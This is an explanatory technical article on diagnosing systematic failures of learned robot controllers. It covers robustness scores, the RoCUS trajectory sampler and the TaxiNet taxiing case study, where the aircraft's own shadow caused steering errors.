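# Diagnosing systematic failures of learned robot controllers from sampled trajectories

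## Learned controllers, trajectories and systematic failures

A robot's controller is the program that turns sensor readings, such as camera images and wheel speeds, into actions, such as steering and motor commands. In a learned controller, at least one part comes from data or trial and error instead of a programmer's rules. Robotics papers often call that part, or the whole controller, a policy. When a robot with a learned controller misbehaves, its developers have to find out whether the failure is a fluke or part of a pattern, and if it is part of a pattern, what triggers it. They work mostly from trajectories, which are step-by-step records of single runs, taken from a simulator or from robots at work.

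The two usual training methods are reinforcement learning and imitation learning. In reinforcement learning, the controller tries actions, often in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward after each one. The training algorithm adjusts the controller to increase the total reward over a run. In imitation learning, an expert, usually a person, demonstrates the task, so nobody has to design a reward. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, trains the controller to take roughly the action the expert took in each recorded situation. Developers of large general-purpose robot models increasingly rely on behaviour cloning, according to *LeRobot* (2026), which describes an open-source robot-learning library.

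### Why developers test instead of reading the code

A programmer can point to the line in a hand-written controller that makes the robot turn when an obstacle comes too close. A neural network's code is instead a short program of multiplications and additions, much the same whatever the robot has learned. The learned behaviour is determined by the weights, which can number in the billions. The network also represents far more quantities than it has places to store them, so each place holds a mixture and no single number stands for "wall" or "chair".

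Formal verification, a mathematical proof that no input in some range leads to a forbidden output, would be conclusive if it were feasible. Research on it is active, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight teams that ran their tools on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. Size is one obstacle to using such tools on robots, and another is that nobody can write down the range of inputs. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022) points out that most arrays of pixel values are not pictures any camera could take, so it is unclear what a proof about "all images" should cover.

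Researchers can read part of a policy's internal activity while it runs. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) split the internal activity of robot-arm policies into separate features. They gave a feature a name, such as "gripper near bowl", only if the name still held on runs they had not used to choose it. When a gripper closes short of a bowl, an observer cannot tell whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or closed the gripper too early, but the named features can distinguish the two. Their alarm, which goes off when the features depart from the pattern of successful runs, scored 0.991 on one policy, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of failing from successful runs. The method still depends on trajectories, because the features come from activity recorded during runs and the researchers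 fitted the alarm to past successes and failures. They also fixed the list of possible names beforehand, so the explanation cannot include a cause that is missing from the list.

Most developers therefore resort to black-box testing, in which they feed the controller situations and watch what the robot does, making no use of the internals. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) counts a system as a black box if its model is unknown or too complex to reason about, so even a developer who has every weight may be testing a black box. Black-box testing can find failures but cannot, in practice, prove that there are none. Confidence grows with the number of runs, at a rate derived in a later section.

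### One robot, five definitions

Take a wheeled robot that carries parcels around an office, steers by camera and must stay at least 0.5 m from every obstacle.

A scenario is the set of conditions for one run, including the robot's start and goal, the furniture layout, the lighting and the people walking about. The scenario distribution describes how often each scenario occurs in the place where the robot will work. For example, an empty corridor at noon may be common and a toppled ladder in the dark very rare. *RoCUS* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2020), which calls scenarios "tasks", argues that testers too often overlook this distribution and look for extreme cases. If a car will only ever drive in New York City, the paper says, it helps little to learn that the car swerves badly when it meets a farm animal at 60 mph. It is more useful to learn that the car swerves mildly at low speed when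 a pedestrian steps towards it.

A trajectory is the record of one run. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook, write it as τ = (x₀, u₀, x₁, u₁, …, x_T), where x is the state (position, heading, speed, the surroundings) and u is the action; in practice the record also holds the sensor readings. Since the controller and the world may both contain some randomness, one scenario can produce different trajectories. The probability of a particular one is

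p(τ) = p₀(x₀) · ∏ₜ π(uₜ | xₜ) · p(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ, uₜ)

Here p₀ is the probability of the starting state, π is the probability that the controller picks action uₜ in state xₜ, and the last factor is the probability that the action leads to the next state. The product covers every step of the run. The formula gives another reason why the weights are not enough. They affect only π, and for a robot that steers by camera even π depends on how each state looks, for which there is no equation. The other factors cover the slippery floor and the door that somebody opens. A developer who understood the network completely would still have to work out what a few hundred of these factors produce when multiplied together.

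A specification is a precise statement of what a trajectory must satisfy to count as acceptable. For the office robot: at every moment t, the distance d(t) from the robot's edge to the nearest obstacle is at least 0.5 m. The robustness score turns this verdict into a number, and for this specification it is

ρ(τ) = minₜ d(t) − 0.5

A run whose closest approach is 0.8 m scores +0.3, one that comes within 0.52 m scores +0.02, and one that comes within 0.35 m scores −0.15. The sign shows whether the robot met the specification, and the size shows by how much it met or missed it. The run at +0.02 would pass a yes-or-no test, though a developer ought to look at it. The size also helps with falsification, the search for scenarios in which the controller violates its specification. Because passing runs have different scores, the search can move towards lower ones long before it finds a violation,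 which it could not do if each run were recorded only as a pass.

A score is only as good as its specification. A robot that never leaves its charging point would satisfy this specification, so developers would have to add a clause such as "reaches the goal within 100 seconds". They would then have to decide how to weight the clauses. Corso and colleagues note that the variable with the largest values can otherwise dominate the score.

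### The same error in two places

Suppose the office robot's network misjudges the robot's heading by five degrees. The robot should drive parallel to the wall but drifts about 9 cm towards it per metre travelled. In a lobby, where the nearest wall is 3 m away, this is harmless: after seven metres the robot is still about 2.4 m from the wall, for a score of about +1.9. In a corridor, 0.6 m from a row of cabinets, the same drift violates the specification after little more than a metre and causes a collision just before seven metres.

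The misjudged heading is a component error, a single wrong output from one part. The collision is a closed-loop failure, a failure of the whole robot over time, as each action changes what it senses next. Testing the network alone would show a five-degree error in both places, with nothing to distinguish the two.

Real robots make more errors where errors do more harm. Chakraborty and Bansal examined a learned navigation controller for a wheeled robot in photorealistic models of buildings, and found that many of the starting states that led to collisions were close to furniture. The robot planned a path around the table or chair, but it did not turn enough and hit a corner or a leg. The robot needs a very precise path close to an obstacle, which is also where its camera has the poorest view. When the researchers moved the starting position back from the chairs, the network got a less obstructed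 view, chose a better waypoint and brought the robot to its goal.

With behaviour cloning, errors can also compound. The demonstrators presumably kept to the middle of the corridor. As the robot drifts towards the cabinets, its camera shows views that appear in few or no demonstrations, so the next error is likely to be larger than the last. Gammelli and colleagues call this mismatch between training and deployment data covariate shift. Because of it, a low error on the demonstrations does not guarantee success in the closed loop, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes.

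### Flukes and patterns

An anomaly is a single run that departs from expected behavior. It may still satisfy the specification (the robot may take an odd detour and arrive safely), and on its own it does not show whether similar runs will recur.

A systematic failure recurs whenever certain identifiable conditions hold. The term comes from reliability engineering. Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2015), an entry in the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines it as a failure that "consistently occurs under particular conditions of handling, storage or use". According to the entry, a systematic failure can be reproduced by applying the same conditions, but not every reproducible failure is systematic. The two are easy to confuse in simulation, because a deterministic simulator repeats any crash exactly when given the same starting state and random numbers.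 If the crash disappears when the robot starts a centimeter to the left, the developers have reproduced a single accident without identifying conditions under which the robot consistently fails.

Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014) gives a second definition, taken from the functional-safety standard IEC 61508, in which a systematic failure has a cause that can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or something similar. Replacing a worn wheel with a new one of the same type would not remove such a cause. For a learned controller, the change might be new training data or a different sensor. Both definitions assume stricter regularity than a robot with noisy sensors will show. If the office robot hits a glass door on 18 of 20 approaches and a wooden door on none, most engineers would still call the failure systematic.

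### From an anomaly to a repair

A diagnosis, carried out in full, has seven steps. The office robot can go through them.

1. Observe an anomaly. At four in the afternoon the robot scrapes a cabinet in the east corridor. The clearance fell to zero, so the run scores −0.5.
2. Gather more trajectories like it. The developers pull every run in that corridor from the logs, along with runs elsewhere that scored below +0.1, since near misses may share the cause. In the simulator they vary the starting position and the hour.
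3. Group them. Some of the low scores come with sunlight on the floor, others with narrow gaps at any time of day. Each group is a candidate failure mode, a set of failures with a common mechanism or trigger.
4. Propose a cause. Perhaps the bright strip of sunlight hides the foot of the cabinet. But the corridor is also busiest at four o'clock, so people in the way are a rival explanation.
5. Test the cause by changing only that condition. The developers keep the start, the furniture and the people as they were and move the sun. If the robot still hits the cabinet, the sunlight was not to blame.
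6. Repair. They might add training images with low sun, or a depth sensor, or a blind.
7. Test again, on the old scenarios and on new ones, because the repair may have made something else worse.

Many investigations stop early. An alarm that detects a bad run is only the first step. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robotic manipulation, reserves the word "diagnosis" for finding the type of failure and its root cause. A success rate is even less informative than an alarm. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) starts from this criticism of success rates, uses diagnosis to choose interventions, and then tracks how the mix of remaining failures changes as the robot improves.

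The fifth step distinguishes a cause from a coincidence, as Chakraborty and Bansal's indoor robot illustrates. In one hallway the robot only had to drive straight on, but the network placed its next waypoint inside the wall to its right. When the researchers changed only that wall's colour, to match a different wall, the network put the waypoint on the floor. The colour therefore mattered, at least for that wall in that view, but this test doesn't show how many other walls would have the same effect. The researchers attributed another collision, with a glass door, to the floor being visible through the glass, but they didn't test this by changing the scene, so the explanation is less certain. For the narrow gaps that the robot wrongly tried to drive through, they suggested depth estimates and extra training but tried neither. They had automated the search for failures, but explaining them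 remained mostly manual.

### Simulation and deployment logs

The fifth step is also where the source of the trajectories matters most. In a simulator, developers can rerun a scenario with only one condition changed, and they can direct the search towards failures without anyone getting hurt. They also know the true distance to every obstacle, so they can compute the robustness score exactly.

A simulator is still a model. The light, friction and passers-by behave as somebody programmed them to, and the scenario distribution is itself estimated from expert judgement or data. The simulator may therefore produce failures that would not occur in the building and miss others that would. A later section covers this sim-to-real gap. Simulation can also be slow. Chakraborty and Bansal needed about 40 seconds to simulate one trajectory of their indoor robot. Simulating one from each of the roughly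 24 million states on their grid would have taken an estimated 11,000 days. Because simulation can take this long, much of the research goes into deciding which runs to simulate.

Deployment logs, the recordings a robot makes while doing its job, capture the mix of scenarios it meets in the real world. With enough logs, developers can look for patterns that nobody thought to simulate. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) sorts records of failures into recurring modes, so that developers can collect training data where it is needed and watch for the same failures later.

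A log cannot be rerun with one condition changed. If the robot had turned left, its camera would have recorded different images, which the log does not contain. The best substitute is to compare runs that differ in that condition and happen to differ in little else. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 trips will also usually be missing from a log of 1,000. Finally, the log depends on the robot's own sensors. If the camera missed a glass door, the recorded distance to the nearest obstacle may omit the door as well, and the run's score will stay well above zero until the robot hits it.

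Developers who have both a log and a simulator can take an anomaly from the log, rebuild its scenario in the simulator, and vary one condition at a time until the failure goes away. They can then make the same change in the building to see whether the real robot responds to it.

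## RoCUS: sampling trajectories that show a chosen behaviour

The second step of a diagnosis is to gather more trajectories like the odd one. RoCUS (Robot Controller Understanding via Sampling) does this in a simulator. Zhou and colleagues built it at MIT for developers who can name a behaviour, such as jerky motion, and want to know when the robot shows it. It samples scenarios that are likely to occur in use and that bring out the behaviour. The developer then plots these scenarios together and looks for what they have in common.

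The chosen behaviour need not be a failure. RoCUS separates intentional behaviours, which the controller's objective rewards, from emergent ones, which nobody asked for. For example, a robot arm whose reward counts only the distance to its target may move smoothly to some targets and jerkily to others, and a success rate would not reveal the difference.

### Likely examples and extreme ones

The idea began with image classifiers. Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Bayes-TrEx*, imagine a developer who wants to see a picture that leaves a classifier undecided between a corgi and a loaf of bread. Bayes-TrEx searches for pictures that get even odds and are also probable under a model of the pictures the classifier will be given. The developer could instead alter any picture until the classifier gives even odds, but the result would almost never turn up in practice, so it would reveal little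 about typical behaviour.

The group compared Bayes-TrEx with the obvious alternative of searching the test set. One of their classifiers counted objects in computer-drawn scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders. Its 15,000 test images included none that it confidently misclassified as containing two cylinders, whereas Bayes-TrEx generated several. On handwritten digits, the 10,000 test images yielded 84 confident errors, but the researchers relabelled those images by hand and found that 60 had been labelled wrongly.

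One scene sampled in the search contained only cubes and cylinders, but the classifier detected a sphere with 97.1% confidence. A heat map of the pixels that mattered most highlighted a small red cylinder. When the researchers removed only that cylinder, the confidence fell to 0.1%, which showed that the cylinder had caused the error.

A search that finds few examples is harder to interpret, because few may exist or the search may be failing. When Booth and colleagues used an image generator that draws sharp, realistic digits, they rarely found any that left the classifier undecided. To test the search, they trained a second classifier to be undecided between each digit and the next, and the same search succeeded for all ten pairs. They concluded that the first classifier was seldom undecided about realistic digits.

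### Turning a behaviour into a probability

RoCUS applies the same approach to robots. Write s for a scenario, τ for a trajectory and b(τ, s) for the behaviour value, a number that says how much of the behaviour the run shows. Many of the behaviours in the paper are averages along the robot's path:

b = (1/L) ∫ V(x) dℓ

L is the length of the path, and V(x) is the value of some quantity at each point x on the path. If V is the distance to the nearest obstacle, b is the average clearance. If V is the distance from the straight line between start and goal, b is the straight-line deviation.

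The developer also picks a target value b\*. Ideally, the method would sample scenarios and trajectories from the posterior p(s, τ | b = b\*), the distribution of runs given that the behaviour value equals the target. But hardly any run hits the target exactly, so the posterior is zero almost everywhere and provides no direction for a search that starts where it is zero.

RoCUS relaxes the condition. It treats the behaviour value as if someone had measured it with a normally distributed error of standard deviation σ, and asks only that the noisy reading b̂ equal the target:

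p(s, τ | b̂ = b\*) ∝ exp(−(b(τ, s) − b\*)² / 2σ²) · p(τ | s) · p(s)

The first factor is largest when the run hits the target and shrinks smoothly as it misses by more, so every scenario that can occur now has some weight and the search can distinguish a near miss from a wide one. The middle factor is the probability of this trajectory in this scenario, and it drops out when the controller and simulator are both deterministic. The last factor is the scenario distribution, which gives common scenarios more weight.

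The choice of σ decides how strict the search is. Booth and colleagues had set it by hand, at 0.05 in all their experiments, which works for confidences because they always lie between 0 and 1. Robot behaviours come in metres or seconds, so in RoCUS the developer chooses a parameter α between 0 and 1, and the method computes the σ for which a share α of ordinary runs has behaviour values within √3·σ of the target. The factor is √3 because a flat distribution reaching √3·σ to either side of its centre has standard deviation σ. If that flat band replaced the bell curve, sampling would amount to running random scenarios and keeping the share α that fell inside. Setting α to 0.1 therefore roughly limits the sample to the tenth of ordinary runs nearest the target, whatever the units. The paper calls this share the "volume" of the sample. A smaller α gives purer examples of the behaviour, and a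 larger one gives a sample closer to the robot's everyday runs.

This is the matching mode, for targets that are numbers, such as a commute that takes exactly an hour. RoCUS also has a maximal mode for goals with no target number, such as "as much swerving as possible". It first expresses the behaviour value as b₀, the number of standard deviations above the average run, and then maps b₀ to the range from 0 to 1 with β = 1/(1 + e^(−b₀)). The target is β = 1. With σ at 0.1, a run one standard deviation above average gets about 3% of the maximum weight, a run at two gets 49%, at three 89% and at four 98%. Beyond about three standard deviations, a more extreme run gains almost no extra weight, and how common its scenario is matters more.

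### Walking through the scenarios

The formula gives the weight of any one run but no direct way to draw samples. RoCUS therefore uses the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a random walk that visits scenarios in proportion to their weight.

1. Start from a random scenario, run the controller in it and compute the weight.
2. Propose a small random change, such as moving an obstacle slightly, and run the controller again.
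3. Divide the new weight by the old one. (If some changes are likelier to be proposed than their reversals, a correction factor enters here. With symmetric proposals it equals 1.)
4. If the ratio is at least 1, move to the new scenario. Otherwise move with a probability equal to the ratio.
5. Record the current scenario, even if it is the same one as before, and go back to the second step.

Suppose the behaviour is straight-line deviation, with a target of 0 and σ of 0.1, and all scenarios are equally likely. The robot's current run has a deviation of 0.25, and the proposed change would reduce it to 0.15. The weights are exp(−0.25²/0.02) ≈ 0.044 and exp(−0.15²/0.02) ≈ 0.325. Their ratio is about 7.4, so the walk always accepts the change. For a change from 0.15 to 0.25, the ratio is e⁻², so the walk accepts it about 13.5% of the time. These occasional steps away from the target let the walk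 leave one group of scenarios and reach another.

The same ratio also depends on the scenario distribution. If the scenario with the deviation of 0.15 were ten times rarer than the other, the ratio would fall from 7.4 to 0.74, and the walk would reject about a quarter of the proposals to move there.

Zhou and colleagues collected 10,000 samples in each search and discarded the first 5,000, because early samples still depend on where the walk started. Each search took one to three hours on an ordinary computer, which requires a fast simulator. Chakraborty and Bansal's photorealistic building simulations take 40 seconds per trajectory, so 10,000 runs would take more than four and a half days, although several walks can run in parallel.

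### A navigation controller that kept to the left

In the first experiment, a point-sized robot crosses a square arena from the lower left corner to the upper right. The obstacles are fifteen randomly placed points, which merge into irregular blobs where they lie close together. One of the three controllers is learned. It is a small neural network that receives the robot's position and 16 distance readings and outputs a heading, and it was trained on demonstrations from a planning algorithm.

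That planner, a rapidly exploring random tree (RRT), is also the second controller. It grows a tree of random collision-free moves until a branch reaches the goal. The third is a dynamical-system controller, a formula that directs the robot straight towards the goal and adjusts that direction to avoid obstacles.

The researchers sampled obstacle layouts in which each controller deviated least from the straight line. For the planner, these layouts had a clear diagonal corridor with obstacles on either side, as expected. The layouts for the dynamical-system controller were similar but had extra obstacles at the two ends of the corridor. This controller's formula keeps bending the robot's path after the robot has passed an obstacle, and with obstacles at the ends, that pull can keep the path straight.

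The learned controller's paths ran mostly to the left of the line. One unlucky random walk could have produced this, so the researchers restarted the walk many times, and the imbalance recurred each time. Nothing in the network's architecture favours a side. By elimination, they attributed the imbalance to chance in the demonstrations and in the training. They did not test this explanation by retraining the network from another random start or on mirrored demonstrations. The sample also covers only the controller's straightest runs, so measuring how often it goes left overall would require ordinary runs.

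The sampled layouts also had obstacles very close to the learned controller's path. The explanation is firmer here. Before training, the researchers had smoothed the planner's jagged paths by repeatedly moving each point to the midpoint of its neighbours, unless that caused a collision. This pulls a path tight around obstacles, like a rubber band, so most demonstrations passed close to them and the network learned to do the same. On a real robot with imprecise motors, this could cause collisions.

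The learned controller also got stuck against obstacles in about 10% of runs. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the controller having no memory and only local readings, but they did not use RoCUS to find which layouts trap it. They found two tendencies that might lead to failures, but did not diagnose the failures that occurred.

### An arm that reached only to one side

The second experiment uses a simulated arm with seven joints, mounted beside a table with a T-shaped divider. The arm starts above the table and has to reach a random point under the divider, on the left or the right. The planner and a controller trained by reinforcement learning both did this well on both sides. But when the researchers sampled the targets that needed the least hand movement, the planner's were mostly on the left. It could reach some targets there in one direct movement, whereas every target on the right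 needed at least one intermediate position.

The repair was to the dynamical-system controller, whose only learned part is a standard classifier fitted to the outline of the divider. The rest is a fixed formula. The controller steered the hand successfully every time in simulations of the hand alone, but less than 15% of the time with the whole arm attached.

Because failures were so common, the researchers sampled successes instead, looking for targets where the hand ended up closest to its goal. All of these targets were on the left. The formula keeps only the hand away from the divider, and the way the arm bends makes its forearm or elbow more likely to catch on the divider's edge when it reaches to the right. The clearance around the edges was originally 10 cm along the hand's longer side. The researchers increased it to 20 cm, which pushed the hand and the rest of the arm further out.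 New samples then showed successes on both sides.

This investigation goes from finding a pattern to making a repair and testing again, which few in this field do. The paper describes the improvement as drastic but gives no success rate after the change. It is also unclear how much the sampling contributed. If the original success rate was near 15%, a hundred random targets would have produced about a dozen successes, all on the left, and plotting them would have shown the same pattern.

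The table gives the average behaviour value for ordinary runs, then for the runs that RoCUS sampled. "Learned" means trained by imitation learning in the arena and by reinforcement learning on the arm. Legibility measures how well an onlooker could guess the goal from the robot's movement.

| Task and behaviour | Sought | Learned | Dynamical system | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena: average jerk | 0 | 0.00070 → 0.00032 | 0.00184 → 0.00146 | 0.00042 → 0.00028 |
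| Arena: straight-line deviation | 0 | 0.378 → 0.301 | 0.256 → 0.084 | 0.470 → 0.162 |
| Arena: legibility | minimum | 0.877 → 0.784 | 0.819 → 0.650 | 0.798 → 0.669 |
| Arena: obstacle clearance | 0 | 0.262 → 0.218 | 0.309 → 0.229 | 0.312 → 0.241 |
| Arena: obstacle clearance | maximum | 0.262 → 0.387 | 0.309 → 0.611 | 0.312 → 0.442 |
| Arm: straight-line deviation | 0 | 0.858 → 0.762 | 0.980 → 0.913 | 1.223 → 0.897 |
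| Arm: distance the hand travels | 0 | 0.958 → 0.691 | 0.934 → 0.623 | 3.741 → 1.192 |

Every average moved in the intended direction, some much more than others. The learned controller's deviation in the arena fell by a fifth, compared with about two thirds for the other two controllers. Its sampled runs, with an average deviation of 0.301, were still less straight than the dynamical system's ordinary runs. The paper gives jerky motion as an example of a behaviour to look for, but the jerk row covers only smooth motion.

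### Why not keep the worst runs?

A developer could skip the random walk, simulate N random scenarios and keep the k runs that show the behaviour most. Zhou and colleagues object that the outcome depends too much on N. In their example, a car swerves most for farm animals and less for pedestrians and dangling branches. If animals appear in 1% of scenarios and N is 50, there is a 60% chance that no run contains an animal. If N is 10,000, about a hundred runs contain one, and a developer who keeps ten runs may see only animals. The developer then concludes that the car has a problem with animals and misses that it also swerves for pedestrians.

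The group showed the effect with the dynamical-system controller in the arena, and Zhou's doctoral thesis, *Techniques for Interpretability and Transparency of Black-Box Models* (2023), gives the numbers behind the plots. The straightest 50 of 100 runs did not reveal the diagonal corridor. The straightest 50 of 10,000 showed a completely open corridor, and the telltale obstacles at its ends had disappeared.

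But the loss of diversity comes from keeping a shrinking share of the runs. A developer who always kept the top tenth could raise N without narrowing the selection, and this would be nearly equivalent to the flat-band version of RoCUS at α = 0.1. RoCUS still has two advantages. Its weights fall off gradually, so a run just short of the cut-off still gets some weight. It also wastes fewer simulations when the behaviour is rare. At α = 0.001, only about ten of 10,000 random runs would be kept, while RoCUS keeps 5,000 samples. Those samples are not independent, however, because neighbouring samples resemble each other and each rejected proposal adds a duplicate.

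### What the developer has to supply

Someone has to write the behaviour as a function, and a function that seems right may not measure the intended behaviour. For example, RoCUS measures obstacle clearance as an average along the path. If the office robot kept a metre away from everything for 20 metres and then scraped a cabinet, its average clearance would still be close to a metre. The scrape would show up in the robustness score, which uses the minimum instead of the average.

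The user also has to supply the scenario distribution. The main argument for RoCUS is that it favours likely scenarios over freakish ones, yet both experiments used uniform distributions, in which every obstacle layout and target was equally likely. Kinds of layout that can arise in many ways still came up more often, but the experiments didn't test RoCUS where some scenarios are common and others rare, as on a city street.

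The search spaces were also small, with thirty numbers describing an arena and three describing a target for the arm. A street scene with weather and other road users needs far more, and Booth and colleagues had already called sampling in high-dimensional spaces an open problem. In a large space, the walk may settle in one region and never reach another where the behaviour also occurs. Zhou and colleagues plotted the behaviour value along three of their walks and saw it stabilise quickly, but this can happen even when a walk misses a whole group of scenarios. They did not plant a known defect in a controller to see whether RoCUS would find it, as the Bayes-TrEx group had done with a deliberately undecided classifier. The method also does not estimate how much of the relevant space its samples cover, a problem discussed in a later section. Booth and colleagues worried that users who see no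 bad examples may come to trust a system too much.

Finally, a person has to recognise the pattern. In both experiments the readers were the researchers, who knew the controllers well, and the patterns were the kind that a two-dimensional plot can show. Zhou's thesis repeats the experiments without adding a user test and leaves the user interface to future work. Other researchers have designed suitable tests. In *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods* (2024), participants watched five explanatory trajectories and then predicted what the robot would do from five random states. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) also has people predict a robot's path in a new environment after watching demonstrations. A similar study could show one group RoCUS samples and another group random runs, then ask both groups which side of the next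 obstacle the robot will pass.

### Starting from a real anomaly

Zhou and colleagues present RoCUS mainly as a tool for testing before deployment, but they also claim that when an anomaly is observed after deployment, "RoCUS can find more samples with the anomaly", which developers could then use to identify patterns of systematic failure. The paper does not demonstrate this use. Both experiments begin with a behaviour the researchers chose, and neither involves a real robot.

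For the office robot that scraped a cabinet, the claim would require the developers to decide what was anomalous about the run. If they choose the smallest clearance, with a target of zero, they get all kinds of scrapes, including ones that share nothing but the contact. If they choose how late the robot turned, they get a narrower set, but they have already guessed at the mechanism. The scenario must also include the condition that caused the scrape. If sunlight on the floor hid the foot of the cabinet and the simulator has no sun, RoCUS will return scrapes with other causes or none at all.

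The researchers add that the method only needs a way to run the controller in a chosen scenario, so it could work on a physical robot. They consider this easy for the arm but hard for a car in traffic, where they suggest using props in place of other vehicles. Each search would still require thousands of runs, which is a lot for a physical arm.

### Later samplers

Later work has applied sampling to failures. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) samples failing trajectories and finds that a neural-network controller fails differently in one direction than in the other, much like the asymmetry in the arena. In *RADIUM*, Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024) weigh how likely a scenario is against how badly the controller performs in it. They want varied examples for retraining as well as for human understanding, because a controller retrained on many copies of one failure will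 overfit to it and become less robust.

RADIUM also automates the repair. It alternates between sampling failures of the current controller and sampling small changes to the controller that avoid them, because each repair makes the old list of failures outdated. It handles controllers that steer by camera, and its faster version uses gradients, which measure how the outcome would change with each input. Zhou and colleagues had ruled out gradient methods because most simulators do not provide gradients. Dawson and colleagues wrote a simulator that does, which meant not using an established one.

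They then ran tests on a one-tenth-scale car. Failures that the method had predicted in simulation also happened on the real car. Over 20 randomly drawn conditions, the repaired controller was five times safer than the original, though 20 runs can support only a rough ratio. The repair does not require anyone to recognise a pattern, but a developer who wants to know why the original controller failed still has to examine the sampled scenarios.

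## TaxiNet: finding why an aircraft taxiing controller left the centreline

TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway using images from a forward-facing camera on the right wing. From each image, a neural network estimates the cross-track error (the aircraft's distance to the left or right of the centreline) and the heading error (the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline). A hand-written rule turns the two estimates into a steering angle. Boeing developed TaxiNet for a research programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency, and did not intend it for service.

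In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) found failures in TaxiNet, diagnosed them, repaired the network and tested it again, all in the flight simulator X-Plane. Boeing gave the Berkeley members of the team the network without telling them which images it was trained on, so they could not guess its weaknesses from gaps in the training data. They later learned how Boeing had trained it, trained their own copy and repeated the experiments. The results were qualitatively the same, and the published numbers come from the repeated experiments.

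### The 1.5 m requirement

Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline at all times. Write c(t) for the cross-track error after t seconds of a 30-second run. The robustness score is then the margin at the worst moment:

ρ = min (1.5 − |c(t)|), over 0 ≤ t ≤ 30

The team also wanted to start the aircraft up to 8 m off the centreline, for more varied tests, and every run that starts more than 1.5 m away violates this specification at once. For those tests they relaxed it: within 10 seconds the aircraft must come within 1.5 m of the centreline, and it must stay there for the rest of the run. Under the standard scoring rules this becomes

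ρ = max over 0 ≤ s ≤ 10 of [ min (1.5 − |c(t)|), over s ≤ t ≤ 30 ]

The bracket gives the worst margin from moment s onwards, and the maximum picks the s for which that margin is highest. A later s leaves fewer moments in the minimum, so s = 10 is always at least as good as any earlier choice. The relaxed score is therefore the worst margin between the tenth second and the thirtieth. An aircraft that starts 6 m off the centreline, reaches it in eight seconds and then strays up to 1.2 m from it scores −4.5 on the strict specification and +0.3 on the relaxed one.

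### 4,000 random runs

The team ran the tests with VerifAI, a toolkit for falsification and the work that follows it (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019, *VERIFAI*). The user describes the possible scenarios, a sampler picks one, a simulator runs it, and a monitor computes its robustness score. The user can write the description in Scenic, a programming language in which a statement such as "place the aircraft up to 8 m from the centreline" defines a probability distribution. Each run of a Scenic program produces one concrete scenario.

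For TaxiNet, a scenario consisted of six parameters:

- the starting distance from the centreline, up to 8 m on either side
- the starting distance along the runway, up to 2,000 m
- the starting heading, up to 30° off the centreline
- the time of day, from 6 am to 6 pm
- the type of cloud, from six options between clear and stormy
- the amount of rain

The program drew most of these uniformly, but it paired rain only with clouds that can produce it. Two thirds of the scenarios were dry, with all six cloud types equally likely, and the rest had rain. The team had also tried adding a tyre mark to the runway, but dropped it because it had a negligible effect.

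Random sampling was enough to find many failures. In more than 4,000 runs, TaxiNet met the relaxed specification only 55.2% of the time and left the runway 9.1% of the time. The cause of these failures was still unclear from the runs alone.

### Three patterns in the error table

VerifAI stores the results in an error table. Dreossi and colleagues describe a table of failures, with one row for each failure and one column for each scenario parameter, but in the taxiing study the table held every run and its score. A developer needs the passing runs too, because with only the failures they cannot tell whether runs starting at 8 am fail unusually often or whether many runs happened to start then.

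The toolkit can search the table automatically, for example by clustering similar rows. But there were only six parameters, so Fremont and colleagues plotted the score against one parameter at a time and found three patterns.

TaxiNet consistently failed to follow the centreline in the early morning and almost always succeeded in the late morning. The team attributed the failures to dim light.

The controller performed similarly along the whole runway except between about 1,350 and 1,500 m, where the median score fell to around −30. A score of −30 means that the aircraft was more than 30 m from the centreline. On the airport map, another runway crosses this one at about 1,450 m, and in the simulated images both the centreline and the edge markings are obscured there.

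At 8 am, TaxiNet did much worse under dark stratus clouds than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did worse under a clear sky. The time-of-day plot combines all weather conditions, so this pattern appeared only when the team drew a separate curve for each cloud type.

The explanations for early morning and for the intersection are plausible, but the team did not test them by brightening the early-morning scenes or restoring the missing lines. They focused their investigation on the third pattern, which was harder to explain and rested on few runs. About one run in nine had a clear sky, so only about 37 of the 4,000 would have been clear-sky runs between 2 and 3 pm.

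### Switching off the shadow

TaxiNet did very well at noon, so bright light could not be the problem. The team compared images from different times and noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. The shadow was much fainter under cloud. The team suspected that a strong shadow caused the network's errors.

To test this, they wrote a new Scenic program with a clear sky and a fixed starting position, in which only the time of day varied. They chose the times with Halton sampling, which spreads samples evenly over a range. They ran the experiment once with X-Plane's shadows on and once with them off. The score fluctuated strongly through the afternoon with shadows on, but the fluctuations disappeared when shadows were off.

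This is much better evidence than the plots, because only the shadows differed between the two series. The switch removed every shadow in the scene, not just the aircraft's, although an open runway has few others. The test also used a single starting position, so it does not show how many of the afternoon failures in the original 4,000 runs had this cause.

### Which component was at fault

TaxiNet could fail because the network misjudged the aircraft's position or because the steering rule responded badly to a correct estimate. To find out which, Fremont and colleagues replaced the network's estimates with the true cross-track and heading errors from the simulator and reran the failures. The aircraft then met the relaxed specification every time, so they concluded that the network's mistakes had caused all the failures.

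The result was this clean partly because they had chosen scenarios in which an aircraft could physically reach the centreline within 10 seconds from every starting position in the program. If that had been impossible from some starts, the test would have failed there even with perfect estimates, and the network would not have been the cause.

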